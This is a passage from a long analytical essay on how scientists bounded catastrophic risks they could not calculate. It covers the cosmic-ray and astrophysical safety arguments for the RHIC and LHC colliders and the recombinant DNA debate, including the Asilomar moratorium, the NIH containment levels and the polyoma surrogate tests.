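2. Very small strangelets must last long enough to do harm. Small lumps are less stable than large ones because of surface effects, and those that shed protons or neutrons should usually vanish within a hundred-millionth of a second.
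3. Collisions of heavy nuclei must be able to make such a strangelet. The chance falls steeply with the strangelet's mass, and it should be lower at RHIC than at older, less energetic machines.
4. The stable form must have a negative charge. Strange quarks are negative, but because they are heavy they should be relatively scarce, which leaves strangelets positive.

The committee thought this reasoning was enough by itself, since several independent theoretical arguments would have to be wrong at once. It did not estimate the probability of that. For further reassurance, it turned to cosmic rays.

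### Why the Moon is still there

The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays directly hit its soil, which contains iron. Over five billion years, about 10²⁸ iron nuclei with more than 10 GeV per nucleon have struck iron nuclei on the Moon. If each of these collisions counts as a trial of RHIC, the bound is 2 × 10¹¹ divided by 10²⁸, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Dar and colleagues saw a flaw in this comparison. When two identical cars crash head-on at the same speed, the wreckage stays roughly where they met, but when a speeding car hits a parked one, the wreckage is thrown down the road. Collisions at RHIC are like the first crash, and cosmic rays hitting the Moon are like the second. A strangelet moving with the wreckage would be nearly still at RHIC, and could settle into the wall of the building and start absorbing nuclei. On the Moon, the same strangelet would travel through the soil at almost the speed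 of light and break up in its first few collisions.

The faster a strangelet is moving, the less likely it is to come to rest intact in lunar soil. In the formula that Busza and colleagues use, a typical dangerous strangelet has about a 17% chance at a tenth of the speed of light and less than a 0.1% chance at a fifth.

The committee replied that strangelets should form at a range of speeds, including some nearly at rest relative to the nucleus that the cosmic ray hit. In the least favourable of the speed distributions it tried, about 5 in 100 million strangelets survive on the Moon, compared with 2 in 100 at RHIC. A strangelet is therefore a few hundred thousand times less likely to survive on the Moon than at RHIC, a factor the committee rounded up to a million. This reduces the 10²⁸ trials to 10²² effective ones, and the bound becomes 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 2 in 100 billion.

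This calculation comes from a revised version of the report, published in 2000. The original version used a factor of ten million because it left out the strangelets that would break up at RHIC itself, so its bounds were ten times weaker.

### Exploding stars

If strangelets form only at rest between the two nuclei, the Moon's survival puts no bound on the risk. Dar and colleagues therefore considered the occasional collisions between cosmic rays in space, a natural version of two beams meeting head-on. When two cosmic rays have nearly equal energies and opposite directions, a strangelet made between them would move slowly enough to survive. Hydrogen between the stars would stop it within about five million years, and it could then drift into the gas from which a new star forms.

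Let p be the chance that one collision at RHIC makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues estimated that over ten billion years cosmic rays would have left about 10⁻⁴¹p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from gas that once filled about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so it would contain about 10¹⁶p strangelets. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars, strangelets would then destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶p stars a year.

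Each of these stars would release about 100 times as much energy, in motion and light, as an ordinary supernova (the explosion of a dying star). A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae in a thousand years. Dar and colleagues assumed that astronomers would have noticed a new kind of explosion half as common, or 2.5 in a thousand years. This makes p less than 10⁻¹⁹. With 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the upper bound on RHIC's risk over ten years is 2 × 10⁻⁸, the 2 in 100 million that Kent warned against quoting as the risk itself.

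Strange matter might also consume stars too slowly to make them explode. The stars would then shine too brightly, which gives much the same bound, unless a star takes longer to destroy than the Earth does. In the most pessimistic case that Dar and colleagues considered, a star takes 100 times as long as the Earth, and the bound weakens to 2 in a million.

This argument also has a loophole, because a strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. Such a strangelet would have time to stop in solid matter and begin to grow if it were made at RHIC, but in space it would decay harmlessly before it reached a star. Busza and colleagues added this possibility to their revised version after corresponding with Kent and with Walter Wagner, a critic of the collider.

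### How far the bounds depend on the assumptions

The table below gives the upper bounds on the probability that ten years of running RHIC would destroy the Earth. "Lower energies" means cosmic rays of 10 GeV per nucleon and above, which match an older Brookhaven accelerator, and "gold" stands for all very heavy nuclei.

| Evidence | Assumption | Original bound (1999) | Revised bound (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
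| Moon | Iron on iron, lower energies | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion |
| Moon | Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Moon | Gold on iron, lower energies | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 1 million |
| Moon | Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | none | none |
| Moon | Strangelets form only at rest between the nuclei | none | none |
| Supernovae | Gold on gold, quick destruction | 2 in 100 million | not revised |
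| Supernovae | Gold on gold, very slow destruction | 2 in 1 million | not revised |
| Supernovae | Strangelets decay before a star forms | not considered | none |

The bounds get weaker when the natural collisions have to match RHIC's more closely, because high energies and heavy nuclei are both rare in cosmic rays. Busza and colleagues accepted looser matches on theoretical grounds, because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron nuclei would produce them nearly as well as gold. With both assumptions, they could tighten the supernova bound to less than 1 in 10²¹.

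Someone who accepts neither assumption, and also allows for both loopholes, gets no bound from any of this evidence. The committee admitted in its revised report that on a worst-case analysis "there is no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". It called the speeds that defeat the Moon argument "bizarre" and the short-lived strangelets "highly contrived", and its confidence ultimately rested on theory.

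Some of the bounds were also easy to mistake for stronger ones. The original report expressed its results as the number of dangerous strangelets that the Moon would have received if RHIC were going to make one. In the second row of the table this number is 10,000. This rules out the possibility that RHIC would probably destroy the Earth, because the Moon's chance of surviving 10,000 expected strangelets is practically zero. But it doesn't rule out a 1 in 10,000 chance that RHIC would make one, because the Moon would then have received only one on average and had a 37% chance of surviving. Kent suspected that the committee had overlooked this when it called the margin comfortable.

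Dar and colleagues made a similar slip when they wrote that their main bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the true risk equaled the bound, a run that long would produce one catastrophe on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

### Kent's other loopholes

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) tried to find every way these bounds could fail. He played devil's advocate because he thought a case for safety needs somebody whose job is to attack it.

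He noted that the Moon argument could fail even without a strange distribution of speeds. If only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make dangerous strangelets, collisions with iron on the Moon don't show whether gold collisions at RHIC are safe, and none of the lunar bounds apply. The argument could also fail if the committee's distribution of speeds was moderately wrong, or if slow strangelets were rarer than in any version it tried. The committee had also guessed at the formula for how many strangelets survive in lunar soil.

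The supernova argument depends on the speed at which strangelets start to break up. Dar and colleagues put this at a tenth of the speed of light, by analogy with ordinary nuclei. Their bound varies with the inverse cube of this speed, so if the true value were half as large, the bound would be eight times weaker. Kent described two other ways the argument could fail. Strangelets might become harmless when they absorb hydrogen, which is most of what they would meet in space, but grow dangerously among the heavier nuclei on Earth. The recoil from absorbing hydrogen and shedding particles might also speed them up again until they broke apart.

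Kent even found a possible danger in positive strangelets. In the Sun, pressure could push nuclei together despite their electrical repulsion, so a positive strangelet might start a runaway reaction there. People do send spacecraft towards the Sun, and one could carry a strangelet there in reused detector parts, which Kent thought were more likely than most objects to be on board. He considered the risk small and suggested careful handling.

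Kent objected to the numerical risk bounds but did not argue that RHIC was dangerous. A bound of 2 in 100 billion is justified only if the chance that its assumptions are wrong is similarly small, and neither group had shown that it was. None of his loopholes weakens the theoretical case against negative strangelets, and several require particles that probably do not exist to behave in rather convenient ways.

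### Black holes at the LHC

Black holes had been easy to rule out at RHIC. Busza and colleagues imagined all the energy of a collision squeezed into the smallest plausible volume, and found that gravity would still have only 10⁻²² of the strength needed to make one. The question came up again for the LHC because some theories give space extra dimensions, too small for us to notice. In ordinary space, doubling the distance between two objects cuts their gravitational attraction to a quarter. If gravity also spread into extra dimensions, it would weaken faster as objects moved apart and strengthen much faster as they came close together. It might then become strong enough for the LHC to make microscopic black holes.

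In *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) give several arguments against any danger from such black holes, each assuming that the previous one fails.

The first is that the black holes would evaporate. Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that black holes should give off radiation, and one this small would evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Hawking's original derivation relied on some doubtful steps, but other physicists have reached the same result in different ways. Quantum mechanics also gives a more general reason to expect evaporation. A heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law prevents a black hole made from ordinary particles from decaying.

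Even if the black holes were stable, many would have an electric charge because they would form from quarks, and matter slows charged particles. The Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones than the LHC could make at its full 14 TeV. Cosmic rays would already have made them in large numbers. If the rays are mostly protons, the Earth has undergone about 10²² collisions above the LHC's energy, compared with about 10¹⁷ that the LHC would make in its lifetime. Since the Earth and Sun are still here, stable charged black holes of this size cannot be dangerous.

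The black holes might still lose their charge, through the same kind of quantum process that makes them evaporate. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which one occurs without the other, but they still examined black holes that lose their charge without evaporating, because the problem of speed returns in that case. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun. Most of those made by the LHC would escape too, but a few might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

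### Two lengths that close the gap

The danger from stable, neutral black holes depends on how quickly they grow. A new one would be far smaller than an atomic nucleus, and at first it could capture matter only at very short range, where the extra dimensions make gravity strong. Beyond a distance called the crossover length, gravity has its familiar weak form. If this length is short, the black hole is still very light when weak gravity begins to govern its growth, and it grows extremely slowly from then on, whereas a longer crossover length can let strong gravity keep it growing quickly through this stage.

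Giddings and Mangano worked out the fastest that basic physics would allow a black hole to grow inside the Earth. They treated the Earth's interior as a fluid that falls freely into the black hole, with no resistance from the forces that hold rock together. If the crossover length is less than about 200 angstroms (20 billionths of a metre), growth takes billions of years, too long to matter before the Sun dies naturally. With four or more extra dimensions, the crossover length is about the size of an atom or smaller. The black hole would then need more than 100 billion years to grow, and even after that it would weigh only about 100,000 tonnes.

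The calculation is much less reassuring if the crossover length is well above 200 angstroms. If there are two extra dimensions, for instance, the minimum time for destroying the Earth falls to tens of thousands of years. To exclude these cases, Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars with about the mass of the Sun in a volume like the Earth's. Matter this dense would stop even the neutral black holes that cosmic rays make. A white dwarf would accumulate thousands of them in ten million years, even on the unfavourable assumption that all the cosmic rays are iron.

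A black hole would also grow about 19,000 times faster in a white dwarf than in the Earth. If the crossover length is more than about 15 angstroms, the black hole would destroy the star within a few million years of settling inside. Yet astronomers know of much older white dwarfs. Only those with weak magnetic fields can serve as evidence, because a strong field drains energy from incoming cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano list eight suitable ones, with masses near or above the Sun's. Their ages range from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. Another method of estimating mass gives a lower value for the oldest.

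A black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth if the crossover length is below 200 angstroms, and the existence of old white dwarfs rules out a dangerous black hole if the length is above 15 angstroms. At least one argument therefore covers every crossover length, and both cover lengths between 15 and 200 angstroms, which leaves some room for error in either calculation.

Which assumption is conservative depends on the question. For white dwarfs, Giddings and Mangano assumed the slowest possible black hole growth instead of the fastest, because assuming fast growth would make the stars' survival look more reassuring than it is.

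Giddings and Mangano also considered neutron stars, which are denser still. Neutron stars have magnetic fields strong enough to keep out most of the cosmic rays that matter, so the argument relies on cosmic rays that hit a companion star and make neutral black holes there. It would weaken if the most energetic cosmic rays turned out to be nearly all heavy nuclei. It is useful mainly as extra evidence for the cases with many dimensions, where black holes would grow too slowly inside the Earth to matter anyway.

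In its June 2008 review for CERN, the LHC Safety Assessment Group, a panel of five physicists that included Mangano, relied on this work and concluded that there was no basis for concern about black holes or the other feared effects. On strangelets, the group also drew on several years of measurements from RHIC, which supported the view that the LHC would be even less likely than RHIC to make them. That August, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga proposed a scenario in which a slowly evaporating black hole would give off dangerous amounts of radiation. Giddings and Mangano replied within weeks that the scenario was inconsistent.

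### When a natural collision is a fair match

A natural collision can have the right energy and nuclei and still be a poor test of a collider, because any dangerous product must also behave similarly afterwards. Strangelets and neutral black holes both raised this problem, since a collider might leave them almost at rest, while a natural collision would usually send them out at enormous speed. Dar and colleagues could use head-on collisions between cosmic rays to study slow strangelets, but Giddings and Mangano point out that neutral black holes made this way would leave the galaxy, because neither gas nor magnetic fields would hold them.

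The damage must also be visible to astronomers. Dar and colleagues considered the possibility that strange matter is stable only in lumps lighter than the Earth, in which case every star might contain a lump nearly that heavy and still look normal. They dismissed this because the underlying physics would have to be tuned to about 1 part in 10⁴⁹, and they treated that precision as if it were the probability. This is reasonable if nothing favours one value over another, but it relies on a judgement about theory rather than astronomical observation.

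The more powerful the collider, the harder it is to find natural collisions that closely match its own. The LHC also collides lead nuclei, at a beam energy about 30 times RHIC's. When Dar and colleagues counted only natural collisions at that energy, their safety margin shrank by a factor of about 53,000. For a similar number of collisions, this turns a bound of 2 in 100 million into about 1 in 1,000. The bound weakened only because fewer such collisions occur in nature, so it doesn't imply that the LHC was more dangerous than RHIC. Dar and colleagues advised finding a better argument before the LHC started. Counting iron collisions as well would increase the safety margin by a factor of about 100 billion, but this assumes that iron behaves like lead.

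A mismatch between natural and artificial collisions matters less when its direction is known. Any black holes made by cosmic rays would move faster than those made by a collider and be much harder to stop, so a star that could stop the natural ones would also stop the artificial ones. Giddings and Mangano chose stars dense enough to do this, so they no longer had to assume that speed makes no difference.

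## Judging a hazard that cannot be calculated: recombinant DNA from 1973 to the early 1980s

Biologists who began moving genes between species in the early 1970s had no theory for predicting how dangerous the results would be, and they disagreed about which gene combinations had already occurred in nature. Hardly anyone gave a numerical estimate of the chance of disaster. Most of the effort went into keeping the altered organisms inside the laboratory until more was known about them.

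### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg of Stanford University wanted to know whether a virus called SV40 could carry a bacterial gene into animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student on the project, was interested in whether SV40's genes would multiply inside bacteria. In June 1971 Mertz described the plans at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and one of the instructors, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, during most of the controversy that followed, recounts the call in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

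SV40 comes from monkeys and causes tumours in hamsters. It had already reached many people by accident, because vaccine makers grew poliovirus in monkey kidney cells and some batches of vaccine contained SV40. Nobody knew whether it could cause cancer in humans. The bacterium was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which lives in the human gut. If a strain carrying SV40's genes escaped, it might settle in people's intestines, spread from person to person and expose them to the tumour genes for years. Pollack spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

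Berg's group joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube in 1972, but Berg decided not to take the next step and put the product into *E. coli*, according to Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Pollack and a colleague had meanwhile drafted a warning to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. They never sent it, as Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*

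One laboratory's restraint mattered less once the work became easy. In November 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published a simple method, which Cohen (2013) describes in *DNA cloning*. They cut DNA with an enzyme, joined a piece to a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium) and put the plasmid into bacteria. Berg later said the work had become simple enough for a high school. Boyer had already described the method at a conference that June, and the scientists there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards.

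By then tumour viruses were only one of the worries. A plasmid might also give *E. coli* a gene for a deadly toxin, or make a disease-causing microbe resistant to antibiotics. According to Grace, scientists also discussed a stranger possibility, a gut bacterium with genes for digesting cellulose, the tough plant material that humans cannot digest.

### No equation and no natural record

Unlike the Los Alamos physicists, biologists had no threshold they could calculate. Infection specialists stressed that a microbe's ability to cause illness depends on many properties working together, according to *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. This was a reason to doubt that one added gene would make a harmless bacterium dangerous, but it also meant that nobody could predict from a list of genes what a new organism would do.

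Some biologists turned to general theory instead. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that natural selection would work against the new strains because they would have to compete with wild bacteria already well adapted to the gut. Experience with laboratory mutants, which are usually feeble, supported his view. Neither the theory nor this experience provided a numerical estimate of the risk, and an organism can do considerable harm before it dies out.

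Biologists also had difficulty using the record of nature, on which physicists later relied for colliders. DNA often moves between unrelated organisms in nature, but Grace notes that biologists did not know this in 1975. Even if they had, natural transfers would have been a poor guide to the experiments. Nature produces many harmless microbes and very few deadly ones, but researchers were not choosing genes at random. They wanted to combine tumour viruses with a bacterium that lives in people.

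The damage might also have gone unnoticed. The loss of the Moon would be obvious, but a bacterium that slowly caused cancer might go unrecognised for decades.

This left people to judge the hazard by analogy. The water hyacinth, brought to the United States from Brazil, had choked waterways across the South, and new strains of influenza regularly cause epidemics. But a bacterium with one foreign gene is still more than 99% the same organism, so comparing it with a newly introduced species is questionable. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that experts disagreed because no scientific method could settle which analogy was right.

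In *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1978) argues that there is a more basic problem than the shortage of data, because it is doubtful that objective probability means anything for harms nobody has yet thought of. People can still have degrees of belief about such harms, but informed scientists held very different ones.

### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

The National Academy asked Berg to lead a committee, which published its recommendations in July 1974 in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's own journal. The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, the first kind would create self-copying plasmids with genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other self-copying DNA. The committee also advised caution about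 joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes its reason, which was that many animal cells contain sequences resembling those of tumour viruses.

The pause was voluntary, and everyone kept to it. Berg's committee had no evidence that any of these experiments was dangerous. It wanted scientists to postpone them until the hazards had been assessed or there were ways to stop the organisms spreading. The second condition mattered because scientists could meet it without knowing how large the danger was.

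About 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar in February 1975. Working groups had prepared reports on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. Berg and Maxine Singer, another of the organisers, wrote twenty years later that there had been few data on which to base a defensible judgement. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research injured someone. According to several accounts, his talk frightened the audience into agreeing on rules the next day.

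The meeting ended the moratorium and recommended that most experiments go ahead under precautions and that a few remain deferred. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind, voted against the recommendations, as did Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Outsiders complained that scientists were judging their own field, and Time's *Doomsday* quotes one critic as saying that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade".

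Scientists could agree on the rules partly because the rules did not require anyone to estimate the probability of a disaster. One scientist might put the chance of an epidemic from a cloned tumour virus at one in a thousand and another at one in a trillion, but both could accept that cloning the virus was riskier than cloning a gene from a harmless bacterium and needed a safer laboratory.

### Containment instead of a probability

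An NIH committee met the day after the Asilomar conference to turn its recommendations into detailed rules, which NIH issued in mid-1976. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, explains the rules in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983).

The rules set out four levels of physical containment. A P1 laboratory was much like an ordinary hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from patients. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inwards so that it could not carry microbes out. P4 laboratories had airlocks and showers, and researchers worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets.

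Biological containment meant using organisms that could hardly live outside the laboratory. Talbot calls it a major advance from Asilomar. Most researchers already worked with K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses counted as EK1. For EK2 and EK3, researchers had to weaken the strain further, for instance by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, or making it sensitive to sunlight and bile. They also had to give NIH data on how well the strain survived.

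NIH then assigned each type of experiment a physical and a biological containment level, and a higher level of one could partly make up for a lower level of the other. For most experiments with random pieces of monkey or human DNA, a researcher could use either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain. NIH banned any deliberate release of the organisms and the experiments it judged most dangerous, including those with genes for powerful toxins. It also required special permission to grow more than ten litres of culture at a time.

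These levels stood in for probabilities in much the same way as "remote" or "improbable" in an engineer's risk matrix, but they prescribed precautions instead of describing how probable the harm was. If the harm from an escape looked more likely, the researcher had to make escape less likely, in the hope that the overall risk stayed low. Nobody needed to calculate that overall risk, and nobody could show that it was the same for a P4 experiment as for a P1 experiment. (Some AI companies have since modelled their own safety levels on this system.)

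The scheme did include one numerical test. To qualify a strain as EK2, researchers had to show that no more than one in 100 million of its cells could keep the foreign DNA alive under laboratory conditions meant to resemble the outside world. This was feasible to test because bacteria are easy to count. By the rule of three, testing 300 million cells and finding no survivors would support the limit with 95% confidence, and less than a millilitre of dense culture contains that many cells.

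The limit applied to each cell, so the number of survivors also depended on the size of the spill. Ten litres of culture at a billion cells per millilitre hold 10¹³ bacteria. If one in 100 million survived, that would leave 100,000 live bacteria carrying the foreign gene. The test conditions also might not have closely matched those in a drain or an intestine. Sheldon Krimsky sat on a citizens' board that reviewed the research for the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. In comments published with Park and Thacher's *Dealing With Experts* (1977), he reports that some members doubted whether results from ideal conditions would hold in everyday laboratory work.

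In Britain, an official report recommended in 1976 that laboratories submit their plans to a central advisory group, as The Press reported in *A new scientific hazard* (1976). By the end of the decade this group had adopted a scoring scheme that the biologist Sydney Brenner had proposed. Assessors scored each experiment on three factors. Access was the chance that the organism or its DNA would get into a person and reach vulnerable cells. Expression was the chance that the foreign gene would be active there and make its product. Damage was the chance that the product would do harm. Assessors multiplied the three scores, each a power of ten, and the result determined the level of containment. For example, a score of one in a thousand on each factor gave a result of one in a billion.

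Most of the British scores were judgements that placed an experiment on a scale whose steps differed by a factor of a thousand, although they looked like probabilities. They made the reasoning easier to check than a P3 or P4 label alone, because a critic could accept the access score and dispute the damage score. The total only ranked experiments, so a score of one in a billion did not mean that one experiment in a billion would hurt somebody.

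### Multiplying the steps

The British scheme relied on an idea that many people used in the 1970s, that a disaster needs several things to go wrong in succession. Stich breaks an epidemic into four steps:

1. Someone makes a bacterium that can cause disease.
2. It escapes from the laboratory.
3. It can live in nature.
4. It competes successfully with wild microbes.

The probability of the epidemic is the product of the probabilities of the four steps. Stich points out that researchers can measure the second and third fairly directly. Since no probability exceeds 1, the product of those two is an upper bound on the probability of the epidemic. For the first and fourth steps, he proposes using the highest figure any responsible scientist would give.

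Suppose, using invented numbers, that one experiment in 1,000 leads to an escape and that an escaped strain has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to survive in nature. The probability of an epidemic is then at most one in a million per experiment. If the most worried experts put the other two steps at 1 in 100 each, the probability falls to one in 10 billion. If laboratories do 100,000 experiments a year, the measured steps alone limit epidemics to an average of one every ten years, while all four steps together give one every 100,000 years. On these numbers, nearly all of the reassurance comes from the two steps that nobody has measured.

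Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. The third must therefore be the chance that a *disease-causing* strain can survive in nature, but it is easier to measure how well ordinary K-12 survives. If the gene that made a strain dangerous also helped it to live in the gut, the measured figure would be too low and the bound would not hold. Experiments that put known disease genes into K-12 were therefore more informative than further counts of how quickly the plain strain died.

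The chain also describes only one way an accident could happen. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that if any step has a probability of zero, the final probability is zero too. That is true of this chain, but an accident could still happen by another route, for example if K-12 passed its plasmid to a hardier bacterium before dying.

A safer kind of calculation put a limit on the harm instead of its probability. After newspapers had suggested that *E. coli* with the human insulin gene might colonise people and upset their hormones, scientists at a workshop in Pasadena in April 1980 worked out how bad this could be. They assumed that the bacteria had escaped, that someone had swallowed them and that they had settled permanently in the gut. They then made several more conservative assumptions:

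- The new strain replaces all the normal *E. coli*, which make up about 1% of gut bacteria.
- It devotes 30% of its protein production to proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin.
- All of the proinsulin passes into the blood, although the gut absorbs proteins very poorly.

The bacteria would then make 30 micrograms, equivalent to about 0.6 units of insulin. The body makes 25 to 30 units a day, so this would add about 2%, too little to notice. For several other hormones the change was below 10%.

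This is the closest the biologists came to the Los Alamos method of exaggerating every unknown and checking whether a margin remained. It worked because insulin has a known effect at a known dose and the gut holds a limited number of bacteria. The same assumptions were less reassuring for other products. They gave a figure of 70 micrograms for interferon, a protein that doctors were testing against cancer. That was about the largest daily dose in use, and nobody knew what years of exposure would do. Thirty micrograms of botulinum toxin in the blood would kill a person many times over. With tumour viruses, the amount the bacteria make does not limit the harm, because a virus can multiply once it gets into a cell.

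### The polyoma experiments

For tumour viruses, scientists needed a surrogate test, which uses a safer stand-in that should show the feared effect if that effect is possible at all. In an early example with plants, *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli* (Szeto, Hamer and colleagues, 1977) reported that the virus's DNA did not infect test plants after it was put into a plasmid and grown in bacteria. But in 1980 other researchers infected turnips with cloned DNA from the same virus after cutting it free of the plasmid. The 1977 result was correct for DNA still in the plasmid but did not hold once the DNA was cut out.

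The main test used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in hamsters but is not known to harm people. Infecting mice with polyoma therefore seemed a good way to test whether *E. coli* could deliver a tumour virus to an animal. Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH led the work.

They first needed to know how infectious the virus's DNA was by itself. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979), Israel, Chan and colleagues report that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus particles at infecting mice. An infective dose of injected DNA was between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least 1,000 times as much, did not become infected.

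The team then cloned polyoma DNA in weakened *E. coli* K-12 and published the results in *Science* the same year. They used a plasmid to carry the viral DNA in one set of experiments and a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) in another. They fed live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then looked for signs of polyoma infection.

The bacteria with the plasmid infected no mice. From the doses, the team concluded that polyoma DNA carried this way was at least ten million times less infectious than the virus. Since bare DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious than the virus, putting it inside bacteria seems to have reduced the danger at least another hundredfold.

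The researchers also got positive results when they injected plasmid or phage DNA without the bacteria, and the arrangement of the DNA affected the outcome. Polyoma's genes form a circle, which the researchers had to cut open to join it to a plasmid or phage. A single copy stays interrupted at the cut. Where two copies lay end to end, an animal cell could cut out one complete circle, and some of these double copies caused infections.

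The Office of Technology Assessment calls the experiment a test of the "worst case". The reasoning was that polyoma is the most infectious tumour virus known for hamsters, so if it is harmless inside *E. coli*, other tumour viruses should be too. Most specialists accepted this, but some thought polyoma might be unusual. At one meeting of the NIH committee, somebody suggested repeating the work with several other viruses, which raised the question of how many would be enough.

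The office also overstated how sensitive the test was. It wrote that just a few molecules of the viral DNA cause tumours when injected, but Israel and colleagues' measurements imply that infecting a mouse took about 20 million to 200 million molecules. A billion bacteria with ten copies each carry 10 billion molecules, so a large dose could still have caused an infection if the animal's body had released a few per cent of the DNA intact. But the result cannot exclude a rare event in which one bacterium delivers one working copy.

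### Was the test designed to reassure?

Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, later found the transcript of a 1976 meeting at which NIH virologists planned the test. According to a summary of her account in Grist, an online magazine, the virologists discussed using bacteria that were good at infecting animals. One of them said that this made more sense scientifically but went "politically in the wrong direction", and they chose weakened bacteria instead. Another participant said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology", and Wright titled her history of American and British policy *Molecular Politics* after the remark.

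Wright also argued that NIH played down the positive results. It presented the research as perfectly safe at a 1979 press conference, and for years afterwards people cited the study as evidence that genetic engineering was harmless.

The remarks in the transcript damage the test's credibility, because a surrogate test is only useful if its designers give the feared effect every chance to appear, and these designers were partly trying to avoid it. The best defence of their choice is that laboratories used K-12 in about 80% of the experiments that the NIH rules covered. A test with weakened K-12 was therefore a fair trial of laboratory practice at the time, but many people read it as a test of whether *any* bacterium could spread a tumour virus, for which it was poorly suited.

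The complaint about the positive results needs some correction. Grist reports that the weakened bacteria themselves gave some animals tumours and that no major journal published the disturbing findings. The Office of Technology Assessment, however, cites the article in *Science* and attributes the infections to free plasmids joined to viral DNA. It told Congress about them in 1981, but only in one line of a footnote. The main text says that polyoma caused no tumours in this form, so a busy reader would have missed the positive results.

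Defenders of the research replied that even the positive results were reassuring, because the cloned DNA was less dangerous than polyoma itself, which scientists already handled. Virologists at a workshop in Ascot, England, had argued in January 1978 that a virus was probably less of a risk inside a bacterium than outside one. This is a good answer to the fear that cloning makes a virus more infectious, but a weaker one to Pollack's original worry that a gut bacterium could take the virus to new places. The Office of Technology Assessment also mentions Pollack's objection in a footnote, and replies that there was no evidence of viruses readily escaping from bacteria to cause infection.

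### Why the rules were relaxed

NIH proposed looser rules in September 1977, and they took effect in December 1978, a few months before the polyoma papers appeared in *Science*. The new rules lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted some altogether. By 1981 researchers could do most work with K-12 at the lowest containment levels. They had never produced a strain that qualified for the highest level of biological containment.

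The most important evidence at that stage concerned K-12 itself. In June 1977, 45 experts in infectious disease and microbiology met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that K-12 does not flourish in the human gut, and that plasmids of the permitted type had not been shown to spread from it to other *E. coli* there. K-12 also stayed harmless when researchers gave it genes that help other strains cause disease. This last finding bears directly on the weak point in Stich's chain, because the researchers had tried to make those strains dangerous.

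Another reassuring discovery, made through recombinant DNA research, was that the genes of animals and plants contain long interruptions, which their cells remove before making a protein. Bacteria cannot remove them, so a random piece of animal DNA is unlikely to work in *E. coli* by accident. This made it less reasonable to fear "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers clone thousands of unidentified pieces. Nobody had known this at Asilomar. Fredrickson later observed that the restrictions agreed there had paradoxically made it harder to find out what the risks were.

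By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones and no one had demonstrated any harm. For three million clones, the rule of three would put the chance of a disaster at no more than one in a million per clone. But this estimate treats all clones as equally risky, although most carried genes that nobody had feared, and the rules banned the worst combinations. It also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. NIH left each institution to decide whether its staff needed medical checks, and the citizens' board in Cambridge had asked for a national register of workers because some diseases take many years to appear.

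Nearly all of the tests used *E. coli*, so the evidence was strongest for that organism. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that other bacteria and yeast might need separate assessments. Krimsky complained in 1977 of "extravagant extrapolations from a narrow data base". The data had improved a great deal by 1981 but still came mainly from one genus.

The danger turned out to be small, so Grace concludes that Asilomar prevented little harm. But the bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that what was known in 1973 or 1975 gave no firm basis for estimating the harm, and that careful deliberation was the prudent course. He estimates that the caution caused at most two or three years of delay. Pollack and Cobb credit the debate with measures that let people use the technology safely.

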